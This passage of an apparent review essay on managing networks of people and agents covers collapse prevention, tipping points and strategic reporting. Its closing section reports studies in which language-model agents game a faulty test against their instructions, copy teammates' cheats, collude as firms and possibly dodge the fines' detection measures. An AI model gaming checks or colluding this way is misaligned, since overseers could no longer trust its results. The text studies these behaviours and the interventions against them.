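M1 reproduced the manager's results on regular networks. For scale-free networks, Oin and colleagues fitted a second rule, M2, which also depends on the degree of the agent at the centre of the pool, to 50,000 decisions. The table gives the percentages for proportional division, equal division and self-allocation, in that order, for three of the 10 or 12 stock ranges in each group.

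| Degree of the central agent | Poorest pools | Next poorest | Richest pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76, 10, 14 | 51, 2, 47 | 87, 12, 1 |
| 3 | 92, 7, 1 | 98, 1, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 4–6 | 94, 6, 0 | 98, 2, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 7–19 | 87, 13, 0 | 89, 11, 0 | 75, 25, 0 |

Peripheral agents have only two neighbours and so only three sources of income. M2 lets them keep a large part of their own pool when its members have moderately low stocks (an average between 67 and 253), which helps them continue cooperating. This is also where M2 imitates the manager least accurately.

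For agents in the middle, M2 relies almost entirely on proportional division. In the poorest pools, it also divides a small part equally, enough to slow a poor member's fall towards the trap without removing the incentive to contribute.

M2 divides a larger share of the pool equally around hubs, up to 32% in one range of fairly rich pools. This spreads resources among the hub's many neighbours, including those who contributed little, and limits how much the largest contributors can accumulate. The hub still receives income from all its neighbours' pools.

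Oin and colleagues summarise M2 as protecting the periphery, rewarding the middle and redistributing around hubs. That is a fair description of how the groups differ, but proportional division makes up more than half of every mixture, and usually more than 85%. A manager using M2 would mostly reward contributions, with exceptions for agents at risk of losing the ability to contribute. It would need data on every agent's stock, contribution and degree, but not the neural network. M2 even held up better than the original manager on networks that were new to both.

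## Preventing collapse and restarting a collapsed network

The social network Friendster began to lose active users in 2009, partly because of technical problems, and ended its social network service in 2011. Each user who leaves such a site makes it less useful to their friends, some of whom may then leave too. A manager who wants to stop this needs to know whose departure would lead many others to leave.

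A network can also fail without losing any members. Some networks can be active or inactive with the same nodes and links, so undoing the damage that caused a collapse may not restore activity.

### Keeping enough neighbours in place

*Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks*, by Bhawalkar, Kleinberg and colleagues, models departures as a game. A member who stays loses k and gains 1 from each neighbour who also stays, while a member who leaves gets nothing, so staying is worthwhile for anyone with at least k active neighbours. If everyone starts active, members with fewer than k neighbours leave, and others may then have too few and leave too. The members who remain when the departures stop form the k-core, the largest group in which everyone has at least k neighbours within it.

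Suppose ten members form a line and each needs two active neighbours. The members at the two ends have only one, so they leave. The next two then have only one each, and after five rounds nobody is left, although eight of the ten started with enough neighbours.

A manager can prevent this by anchoring some members, which means ensuring they stay whatever their neighbours do. *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks Gets Harder* (2013) suggests anchoring them with extra incentives or discounts. In the line, anchoring both ends saves all ten members. Each end is only one neighbour short, so a subsidy of 1 per round is enough. Anchoring one end saves nobody else, because departures still spread from the other end. A manager that judged anchors one at a time would see no benefit in the first.

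Linking the two ends to each other would also save everyone, since each member of a ring has two neighbours. One new link would replace two permanent subsidies. But under either solution, if a member without an anchor leaves for some other reason, all the others without anchors will follow.

The anchored k-core problem is to choose at most b anchors so that as many members as possible stay. For k = 2, Bhawalkar and colleagues found a fast algorithm that always gives the best answer. Members of the 2-core stay without help, so the algorithm treats them as a single node. The rest of the network is branches without loops. If a branch is attached to the core, one anchor at its tip saves the whole path back to the core. A separate branch needs two anchors, best placed at the ends of its longest path. The algorithm compares these two options, places the anchors for the better one and repeats.

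Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that when k is 3 or more, it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where the anchors can save a fixed share of all members from networks where they can save only a small multiple of b. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation for every network. Bhawalkar and colleagues did find an efficient exact method for networks similar enough to trees. Managers of other large networks will probably have to rely on rules of thumb.

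### Firms that leave a collaboration

*Intervention scenarios to enhance knowledge transfer in a network of firms* (Schweitzer, Zhang and Casiraghi, 2020) models a more gradual decision to leave. Each firm gains knowledge from its partners, loses some over time and bears a cost for the links through which it shares knowledge. If its knowledge is below a threshold or has grown too little since the last period, it considers leaving and has a 10% chance of doing so each period. When a firm leaves, its former partners learn less and may leave too. Even a well-connected firm with a lot of knowledge can leave if its knowledge grows too slowly.

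In simulations that started with 200 firms, the median time for half of them to leave was 17 periods. Schweitzer and colleagues then tested a small subsidy that cut the costs of 40 selected firms by 10% once 5% of firms had left. If all firms had equal costs, this would reduce total costs by 2%. When the 40 were the firms best able to steer others as driver nodes, most firms remained after 100 periods in more than half of the simulations. Choosing the firms with the most knowledge worked nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. Schweitzer and colleagues did not test the subsidy on 40 random firms, so it is unclear how much the selection mattered.

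In their other scheme, new firms replaced those that left and linked to random partners. When no firm wanted to leave, which happened about once every ten periods, the manager forced a firm in the densely linked core to leave the network. In 100 simulations with 20 firms, no network broke down in roughly 50,000 periods. When the manager instead removed the firm with the least knowledge at these times, the median time to breakdown was about 1,300 periods. Schweitzer and colleagues compare the forced departures to small forest fires that prevent large ones.

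The expulsion scheme had an endless supply of new firms, and its firms no longer left because of disappointing growth, so these results do not mean that expelling a core firm is better than subsidising 40 firms. Expulsion saves the cost of subsidies, but the manager needs the authority to expel a successful member.

### The innermost core

*The k-core as a predictor of structural collapse in mutualistic ecosystems* (Morone, Del Ferraro and Makse, 2018) uses k-cores to predict the collapse of systems whose members make no decisions. It models species that benefit one another, such as plants and pollinators. When these benefits weaken, a species needs more surviving partners to keep supporting others. The whole system collapses once the number of partners needed exceeds the largest k for which the network has a k-core.

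Morone and colleagues derived this by treating a species' support for its partners as either on or off, then checked it in simulations where support varied gradually. In a plant-pollinator network from the Chilean Andes, the innermost core was a 4-core, and the simulated ecosystem collapsed when K reached 4. Species in the outer layers died out first, and total abundance dropped sharply each time K passed a whole number.

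Species outside the surviving core benefit from it without supporting it, so losing them does no further damage. To keep as many members as possible, a manager should look for anchors near the edge of the network, where a little help can save a whole branch, but to prevent total collapse it should focus more on the innermost core.

### Tipping points in one equation

Barzel, in *Resilience of Complex Networks*, presents a theory that Gao, Barzel and Barabási published in 2016. Each node i has a level of activity xᵢ, which changes according to

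dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + Σⱼ AᵢⱼQ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

F describes how a node's activity changes without neighbours, Q describes the effect of a neighbour, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. The theory replaces all of these equations with one:

dx/dt = F(x) + βQ(x, x).

Here x is an average that gives more weight to nodes with more links, and β summarises the network. If all links have strength 1 and work in both directions, β is the average degree (the number of links per node) plus the ratio of the degree variance to the average degree. A network where every node has four links has a β of 4. A network with the same average degree but a variance of 12 has a β of 7, so hubs make it more resilient. The reduction is approximate and assumes different nodes have similar neighbourhoods.

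For example, suppose that activity fades without support, that support from neighbours levels off, and that there is a small constant inflow of activity from outside:

dx/dt = 0.1 − x + βx²/(1 + x²).

Solving for the values at which x stops changing gives the following table.

| β | Failed state | Level above which activity recovers | Active state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.12 | Never recovers | None |
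| 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 2.16 |
| 3.0 | None | Always recovers | 2.75 |

A network that starts at β = 3 and loses links until β = 2 is still active. If β falls below 1.79, activity drops to about 0.13. Restoring β to 2.5 then raises activity only to 0.17, although it was 2.16 at the same β before the collapse. Activity recovers by itself only if β exceeds 2.60. The values 1.79 and 2.60 are tipping points, and this dependence on the network's past is called hysteresis. Without the inflow, the failed state would be stable at every β, so rebuilding the network alone would never restore activity.

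The review *Network resilience* (2020) compares such a system to a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Someone can push the ball over the ridge or change the landscape so that it rolls across. In the example, a manager at β = 2 can push activity above 0.50 for a while or increase β. The manager could also raise the constant inflow from 0.10 to 0.14, which would remove the failed state.

A network may show warning signs before it collapses. Near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, its successive states become more alike, and its fluctuations grow. In the example, a small disturbance to the active state takes 0.9 units of time to halve at β = 3, 1.7 at β = 2 and 6.9 at β = 1.8. A ring of members who each need two neighbours would show no such signs, because nothing changes until the first member leaves.

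Managers should not assume that every sudden drop involves hysteresis. *Network resilience* notes that a system with only one stable state under any given conditions can also change abruptly, and that this is hard to tell apart from a drop with hysteresis. In a system with only one stable state, undoing the damage would be enough to restore it.

### Rebuild, then restart

In the brain, too, repairing damaged connections may be necessary but is generally not enough to restore function, according to *A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025). It cites a two-step method from Sanhedrai and colleagues (2022) for reviving a network. First, the manager adds nodes or links, or strengthens existing links, until an active state is possible and activity can spread from one node to the next. The manager then holds only one or a few nodes at a high level of activity until the rest of the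 network recovers, and then releases them.

Forcing a node harder can't make up for a poorly connected network, because the support the node gives its neighbours levels off as the forcing increases. In simulations of gene regulation, one sparse network stayed inactive however strongly Sanhedrai and colleagues forced a node. In a denser network with links of the same strength, holding the node at 1.1 activated the network, but 0.9 was too low.

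The repaired network does not have to match the original. In a simulated yeast cell that had lost 30% of its nodes and links, some of them permanently, three different repairs each allowed a single node to restart the rest. One relied mainly on stronger links, and another added many nodes and links. A manager who cannot persuade former members to return may therefore be able to recruit others or strengthen the remaining relationships instead.

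The theory was derived for very large networks with few short loops and a constant force on the controlled node. *Reviving networked multi-dimensional dynamical systems* (2025) extends it to a finite number of nodes, each described by more than one quantity. The goal is to predict whether a restart will work, using general information such as the network's size and average degree.

### Collapses that spread between systems

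Rocha and Crépin (2025), in *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts*, studied large, lasting changes in ecosystems and the climate that can trigger one another. They used causal diagrams of 30 such changes to estimate what share of the variables an ideal manager would have to influence. For the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the share was at least 40%, and it averaged 49% when they combined its diagram with that of another change. Managing two changes together was easier if they shared causes, but harder if combining them created new feedback loops.

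They also simulated networks of 25 to 100 patches, such as lakes, that exchange either a pollutant or a living resource. They combined four network sizes, three types of structure, four densities and two coupling strengths, and generated 100 networks for each of the 96 combinations, giving 9,600 for the pollutant and 9,600 for the resource. In each network, the manager removed pollutants or stopped the harvest only in patches selected at the start.

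With the pollutant, more patches recovered in denser networks, especially when coupling was strong. With the resource, fewer recovered on average as density increased, except in networks with hubs and weak coupling, where every patch recovered at any density. A likely explanation is that extra links carry pollutants to places where the manager can remove them, but carry the resource away from places that are starting to recover. A manager therefore needs to know what flows through the links before deciding whether to add more.

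Many networks recovered only partly. Rocha and Crépin think this is probably because the direction of flow between patches can change, so the patches selected at the start may no longer be the right ones. They recommend continued monitoring. They did not intervene in randomly selected patches for comparison, so the simulations cannot show how much the selection helped.

### Agreeing in time to save a shared resource

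People may have to cooperate before a resource shows any sign of damage. In *Dynamics of collective action to conserve a large common-pool resource*, Andersson, Bratsberg and colleagues (2020) simulated this problem for resources such as the atmosphere. Each of about 1,000 agents had a level of cooperation between −1 and 1, and most started by defecting. Neighbours influenced one another, and a weak outside influence, such as the political climate, pushed everyone towards cooperation.

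The agents quickly split into groups of cooperators and defectors. The outside influence then slowly shrank the defecting groups from their edges. At a strength of 0.0103, about half of the networks ended in full cooperation and half in full defection. At 0.015, the networks moved towards full cooperation. Near such a tipping point, a manager could achieve a lot with slightly more influence, or waste its effort by using slightly too little.

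Once the groups had formed, making the best-connected agent a permanent cooperator sped up agreement substantially. Strengthening the outside influence had the largest effect of the interventions tested, but Andersson and colleagues did not consider how hard each would be in practice. More links also helped, whereas under the rule b/c > k they make cooperation harder. The results probably differ because these agents incur no cost for each neighbour they help. The model leaves out the resource itself, so it can show what speeds up agreement but not whether agreement comes in time.

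### Which of these systems involve choices

| Model | What a node does | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Bhawalkar and colleagues | Stays or leaves, whichever pays more | Impossible, because benefits go only to those who stay |
| Schweitzer and colleagues | Leaves according to a fixed rule about its knowledge | Some firms benefit without sharing, but none can choose to |
| Andersson and colleagues | Changes its behaviour under social influence | No payoffs |
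| Morone and colleagues; Barzel; Rocha and Crépin | Grows, decays or exchanges material | No choices |

Only Bhawalkar and colleagues' model is a game in which each member's best choice depends on what others choose. Even in that game, members gain from taking part once enough of their neighbours do, whereas in the donation game defecting gives a higher payoff whatever their neighbours do. Anchoring can therefore keep people in a network without making them cooperate.

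Restarting cooperation is also harder than restarting activity. An active node in Sanhedrai and colleagues' models makes it easier for its neighbours to become active, whereas agents who imitate success will not copy a lone cooperator. A manager would therefore probably have to start with a cluster of cooperators or pay the first few.

### Acting early or late

The line of ten members lets us compare what prevention and recovery require. Suppose members who have left return as soon as two of their neighbours are active. After a collapse, two neighbouring members without anchors can never return, because each needs the other to be active first. The members at the ends can't return without anchors either, because they have only one neighbour. The manager therefore has to anchor at least every other member as well as both ends.

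| | Anchors needed before a collapse | Anchors needed to restart | Anchors needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Line with its ends linked | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In a line of 100 members, preventing collapse would still take two anchors, but restarting the network would take 51. A manager who first links the ends and then anchors every other member follows the same two steps as Sanhedrai and colleagues' method, and can withdraw completely once everyone is back.

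In the one-equation example, the manager can prevent collapse by keeping β above 1.79. To reverse a collapse by rebuilding alone, the manager has to raise β above 2.60. If every node has the same number of equally strong links, restarting the network this way takes about 45% more links than the minimum needed to keep it active.

Prevention can cost more than restarting a collapsed network, because the manager may pay for years to avoid a collapse that would never have happened. If prevention always works and costs m per period, it is worth paying for when m is less than q(R + L), where q is the chance of a collapse in each period without prevention, R is the cost of restarting the network, and L is the loss while it is inactive. The manager can reduce the cost by waiting for early departures before acting, as in Schweitzer and colleagues' subsidy scheme, but must then respond quickly. In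 half of their simulations without a subsidy, most of the firms had left within 17 periods.

Recovery usually requires more authority too. Before a collapse, a manager may only have to offer a discount to members who are inclined to stay. Afterwards, it may have to recruit new members, create links and keep some people active while they get little in return. A manager that can only make offers people are free to refuse therefore has a strong reason to act while membership still benefits them.

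## Missing information, false reports and refusal

The manager in Galeotti and colleagues' model knows every link and every agent's initial incentive, and the agents in Chen and Heydari's simulations cannot refuse a change. Few real managers have either advantage. A health authority, for example, may not know which hospitals share supplies, and the hospitals may exaggerate their needs or ignore the authority's plan.

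### Planning for the worst network

In *Robust Intervention in Networks*, Jeong, Lim and Shin (2025) study a manager that divides resources among agents who then trade, share or otherwise affect one another. If each agent j receives xⱼ, agent i's outcome is the sum of Gᵢⱼxⱼ over all j, where Gᵢⱼ is the influence of j's resources on i. The manager knows the mean and variance of every influence, but not how the influences vary together. For example, it doesn't know whether two hospitals tend to pass on less than expected in the same week, or whether one tends to make up for the other.

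The manager therefore plans as if an opponent will choose the correlations after seeing the plan. In a simple version, it picks the x that minimises the worst-case value of

½(E‖Gx − z‖² + c‖x − x⁰‖²),

where z lists the target outcomes, x⁰ is a reference allocation, and c is the cost of departing from it. Jeong and colleagues prove that there is one best plan and one worst case. If the manager gives positive amounts to two agents, the worst case is that their influences rise and fall together, because otherwise the errors would partly cancel.

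In their two-agent example, a unit given to agent 1 raises both agents' outcomes by m on average, with a standard deviation of v. For a unit given to agent 2, both numbers are 1. The targets are 1 and the reference allocation is zero. With m = 2 and c = 4, their formula gives these plans:

| Uncertainty about agent 1 | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Expected outcome (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
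| None about either agent | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| v = 1 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| v = 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| v = 3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Once v exceeds about 2.56, the manager gives more to the less influential agent. It also gives less in total, so the expected outcome falls further short of the target. Some of this caution may be unnecessary. At v = 3, a manager that knew the influences were independent would give 0.11 and 0.20 and expect an outcome of 0.41.

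Means and variances for every pair of agents are still a lot to know. *Learning to target with network interference* (2026) considers a manager that starts without knowing the network and learns whom to target by trial and error. Even limited knowledge of who affects whom makes this learning much faster, and ignoring network effects leads to poor results. The method requires knowing how sparse the network is, which the manager may have to estimate from a pilot study.

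### Polling one agent at a time

A manager can also ask the agents, but they may answer in whatever way gets them a better deal. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, propose an algorithm called Poll for a manager that sets one public price per activity, such as a research subsidy for each field. Efforts are complements, and each agent's costs are private. With a single activity, the best price is

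p* = p⁰ / (1 − φ/μ),

where p⁰ is the initial price and μ measures how costly it is for the manager to change it. The number φ is the average of (centrality of i)²/λᵢ over all agents, where λᵢ is agent i's cost of effort. The centrality is Katz–Bonacich centrality, with each link weighted by the ratio of the two agents' costs. Calculating φ exactly requires the whole network and everyone's costs, which is impractical for a large population.

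Poll estimates it from small samples:

1. The manager picks an agent i at random and starts two random walks from it. Before each step, a walk continues with probability δ, the strength of neighbours' influence, and otherwise stops.
2. Each walk multiplies together the numbers of neighbours of the agents it leaves, which corrects for following only one of many routes. This gives the products d₁ and d₂.
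3. Agent i and the agents at the ends of the walks report on their costs, λᵢ, λ₁ and λ₂. The manager's estimate of φ is d₁d₂λᵢ / ((1 − δ)²λ₁λ₂).
4. The manager moves the price a small step from its current value p towards p⁰ + (estimate × p)/μ.

Suppose every agent has four neighbours and a cost of 1, and δ is 0.05. The true φ is then 1.56. About 90% of polls give 1.11, because neither walk leaves its starting point, and another 9% give 4.43. Single polls are therefore far off, but they average out to the true value over many small price changes.

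The number of polls depends on how much agents differ in their costs and positions, not directly on how many agents there are. A network with one very large hub can therefore need far more polls than a large regular network.

Zhang and colleagues tested Poll on a network of 317,080 researchers linked by co-authorship, with a simulated agency funding ten fields. Poll came within 0.001% of the maximum welfare gain after roughly 12,000 exchanges between pairs of agents. Three other distributed methods needed 316 to 1,572 times as many. To come within 0.00001%, they needed only 10 to 48 times as many as Poll.

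The test was easy in some respects. Its settings imply that the best funding levels were at most about 4% above the initial ones. They also kept every researcher's centrality between 1 (no influence from neighbours) and 1.25. Poll works best when neighbours' influence is weak, so its advantage could be smaller where that influence is stronger.

### Why withheld information can discourage lying

An agent gains from a higher price, but it may not know which lie would raise it. Reporting a lower cost makes the agent seem keener on the activity. But in this model, an agent with higher costs also benefits more from its neighbours' efforts, so reporting a higher cost can raise the price instead. If an agent reports ρ times its true cost and assumes that the agents at the ends of the walks have costs like its own, the part of the price change that depends on its report is proportional to

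1/ρ + κρ, where κ = δ²d₁d₂/(1 − δ)².

Only the manager knows the walks, and therefore κ. It sends the agent several summaries of walks and announces that only one is real. The rest are decoys. Suppose the manager would believe any cost between half and double the true one, and the agent considers two values of κ:

| Change in the agent's gain | Reports half its cost | Reports double its cost |
|---|---|---|
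| If κ = 0.25 | +0.88 | −0.25 |
| If κ = 3 | −0.50 | +2.50 |
| Average of the two | +0.19 | +1.13 |

An agent that judges each report by its worst possible outcome will tell the truth, because either lie could leave it worse off, but one that averages over the possible outcomes will lie. The decoys make lying more tempting for an optimistic agent.

In simulations with 1,000 agents programmed to consider only the worst case, the share of truthful reports rose from 0% without decoys to 100% with well-designed ones. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how people would behave. On the co-authorship network, the decoys stopped all lying only if agents gave the worst case at least 80% of the weight. Truthful reporting cut the average price error from 22% to 0.2% when δ was 0.01 and the differences in costs were smallest, but when δ was 0.05 the error stayed near 9%, probably because the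 polls were so noisy.

The guarantee also assumes that agents care only about the next price change, since they don't expect to be polled again. A firm that answers every year might learn to recognise decoys. Zhang and colleagues describe a payment scheme for agents who only want to maximise their earnings, but the manager must be able to collect money after each report.

### Commands, recommendations and payments

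Accurate information is of little use if agents ignore the resulting plan. A command makes refusal a breach of the rules. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workplaces where AI systems expected workers to follow their assignments, and deviating had negative consequences. One human manager complained that when workers ignore the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else". This supports using commands in a network, where one refusal can spoil a plan for people who complied. But a manager who issues commands also needs a way to correct mistakes. Warehouse workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) had to appeal to a human manager when the algorithm treated them unfairly. Refusal can also be useful when instructions are unethical. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* found, in four experiments with 1,701 participants, that people were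 less willing to follow such instructions from an AI than from a human.

A manager that only makes recommendations, as McKee and colleagues' did, depends on people continuing to accept them. Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, simulated an aid organisation that offers services such as solar panels to 15 households in a network. A household accepts with probability τ, its trust in the organisation. After each round,

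new τ = ½τ + ½(0.8u + 0.2f),

where u is the average quality of the services it has received and f is the equality of services among the household and its neighbours.

Well-connected households lost trust more easily because they saw more cases of unequal treatment, so the hubs that a manager most wants to reach may be among the first to refuse. The model probably exaggerates how fast trust disappears, though. The organisation has one unit of quality to divide among 15 households in each round, so even equal division pulls trust down towards 0.25, hardly better than the 0.20 that results from giving them nothing.

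When the organisation cared equally about saving resources and providing services, and trust was low, knowing each household's trust helped it meet its own goals but did not make the outcome fairer. Balepur and colleagues suspect that it stopped serving households that were likely to refuse. An organisation that had to infer trust from whether households accepted services divided them more equally. A quota, which penalised the organisation for serving fewer than half of the households, also improved fairness and trust in some cases.

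People who are paid to comply judge the payment by more than its size. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 players of the video game Minecraft make a tool in three ten-minute rounds. A manager rated each attempt as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

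| Manager | Average pay per round | Effect compared with human managers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| AI using rules defined by people | 18 cents | No detectable loss of perceived fairness or motivation |
| AI trained on ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Lower perceived fairness and motivation |

Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation". However, the rule-based AI rated 88% of attempts as intermediate, and 61% of workers gave themselves the same rating, so many workers had no reason to feel underpaid. Workers also could not talk to one another. A 40% pay cut would be harder to hide in a network where neighbours compare their pay.

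Other studies of algorithmic managers have had different results. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomous and intended to resist more than people monitored by a human. Both effects were smaller when the monitoring was presented as a way to help workers develop. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a field experiment that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in performance, motivation or perceived fairness, but also studies in which people felt that an AI manager lowered their status. According to HKUST's *AI managers may be efficient. Do workers trust them?* (2025), trust depends on how much empathy the situation demands. A manager's purpose and its treatment of people are therefore likely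 to matter at least as much as whether it is an algorithm.

### When the right to leave restrains a manager

Agents who cannot change a manager's decisions may still be able to leave. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) model groups whose members share a fixed cost and let one agent, the centre, control their decisions. The centre can exploit a member for private gain, but the member may then leave, which increases everyone else's share of the cost.

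In their main example, the fixed cost is 1 per round, exploiting a member gains the centre 0.4 per round, and members can leave only every five rounds. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.99. Exploiting one member until it can next leave is worth 1.96 to the centre. If that member then leaves for good, a centre with seven members (including itself) loses 2.26 in higher costs, but one with eight loses only 1.70. The option to leave therefore protects members in groups of up to seven. This limit is lower if members must wait longer to leave, or if an exploited member is less likely to notice and leave.

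The limit also depends on nobody replacing the member who left. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with 30 language-model agents each, in which exploited members always left but new or returning members could take their place. Groups grew to as many as 14, and centres exploited members roughly half the times they could. When everyone started under a single centre, the members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed independent.

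An outside manager may have even less to lose than these centres, because it doesn't share the group's costs. If its objective is the average payoff of those who remain, its score could improve when unhappy members leave, so the objective should also count the people who leave. Departures can also spread, as in Bhawalkar and colleagues' model, so the right to leave, which protects each member, could unravel the whole network if the manager behaves badly.

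### Consent, surveillance and the objective

People can obey a manager or stay silent without accepting it. In the model of *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), people hide more of their disagreement as surveillance or punishment increases, and a harsh enough policy can silence everyone. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) simulates an authority that rarely responds to protest. In one scenario, 79% of agents became inactive but inclined towards radical action, so a manager that watched only behaviour would see a calm population. *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025) models a different danger, in which agents who control free-riders help society until there are too many of them or they take too large a share of what it produces, and can then cause its collapse.

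The argument for intervening anyway is that everyone loses when cooperation declines. McKee and colleagues' manager raised cooperation, while cooperation fell in groups whose links never changed. Leaving people alone is not neutral, since cooperators never agreed to let their neighbours exploit them.

But someone who agrees to change one link has not necessarily agreed to have a manager, and a gain in total welfare can hide losses to particular people. Someone also has to decide what counts as a gain. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (2025), 310 people were recruited to choose between games with different features. They preferred adding efficiency to a stable game 82% of the time, and adding fairness 65% of the time. This gives some support to managers that maximise welfare, but a sizeable minority of choices went the other way, and preferring one laboratory game to another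 does not give anyone permission to run a real network.

The objection to surveillance is the easiest to partly answer. Poll's manager stores only prices, and agents send it a response to the current price instead of their full cost data. But a manager that rewires links around defectors has to know who defected.

Letting people opt out would make consent more meaningful, but a network makes this difficult. If a fifth of agents opt out and a link change needs both agents to take part, the manager can act on only 64% of pairs. The agents most likely to opt out may be the defectors the manager is trying to influence. Someone who opts out is still affected, because the manager continues to change their neighbours' behaviour and connections. They could avoid this by leaving the network, but that may be worse for them than the manager's interference.

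Participatory design, in which members help choose the objective and the rules, addresses more directly who decides. One version is the manager described by Tacchetti and colleagues, which is trained to win players' votes. Yet a majority can vote for rules that harm a minority, and taking part can be a burden. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) studies this burden in groups of five who vote on how to divide a shared pool, where a vote is free or costs 1 or 3 units out of an income of 10. Even when voting is free, people who join later will live under rules they did not help choose.

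Openness can also conflict with truthful reporting. Members can judge a rule properly only if they understand it, and Koster and colleagues' players preferred the rule that the experimenters had explained. But Poll's decoys work only while agents cannot tell which walk is real. Members could agree in advance to let the manager keep this secret, but they would then need an auditor they trust to check how it uses that secrecy.

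## Managing networks of AI agents

Unlike a manager of people, a company that runs a team of AI agents can choose which agents exchange messages, rewrite their instructions, read their records and replace any of them, all without asking for consent. Most such agents run on language models, which decide what to do by generating text. Few researchers have tested a manager on a network of these agents, but there is better evidence on how behaviour spreads among them when nobody intervenes, which is the problem a manager would face.

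### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

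Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' latest code. An automatic check labelled the code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Because these were live teams, part of this difference may have arisen because some problems led to more cheating than others. But when Vaid planted the record, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

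Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

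All of this cheating occurred on one programming problem. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater. The published counts imply that this second problem was used in four of the 12 networks. The experiment is not a social dilemma, because cheating did not harm the cheater's neighbours, but it does show that behaviour can spread across a link even when both agents' instructions forbid it.

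### Why rejecting a cheat gave little protection

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line was included saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, and it also provides working code for a test that no honest solution can pass. Rejection removes the apparent permission but leaves the code visible. The automatic labels also marked honest code as rejected because it failed the faulty test, so an agent could not tell from the label alone that a teammate had broken a rule.

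Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already labelled it as accepted. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. A manager could also delete rejected cheats from the record, or cut the link before the neighbours see them, but nobody has tested whether deletion stops cheating from spreading.

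### Fines and mediators

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, came closest to testing a manager that changes payoffs. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of each of two goods to produce. Firms in this market can collude by each specialising in one good, which raises prices, so the manager's task was to break up cooperation that harmed customers.

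The manager was a program with published rules. When production became too concentrated or specialised, it issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and in a few cases a suspension. Firms that returned to competing earned credits against their fines. Such a scheme deters collusion if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

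| 90 runs in each condition | No manager | Written ban in the instructions | Fines and credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Average scores fell under the fines in all six pairings of models, three of which combined different models. But the score uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that triggered the fines, so some firms may have learned to avoid detection in ways that did not help customers. The manager also had to keep intervening, imposing 427 fines and taking action in 81 of the 90 runs. The experiment had only two firms, so it could not address which members of a network to fine.

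A manager can instead offer to act for agents that ask it to. Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate their decisions to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four small social dilemmas. All six models defected in the unmodified games. Mediators and binding contracts were the most effective remedies, ahead of repeated play and reputation systems.

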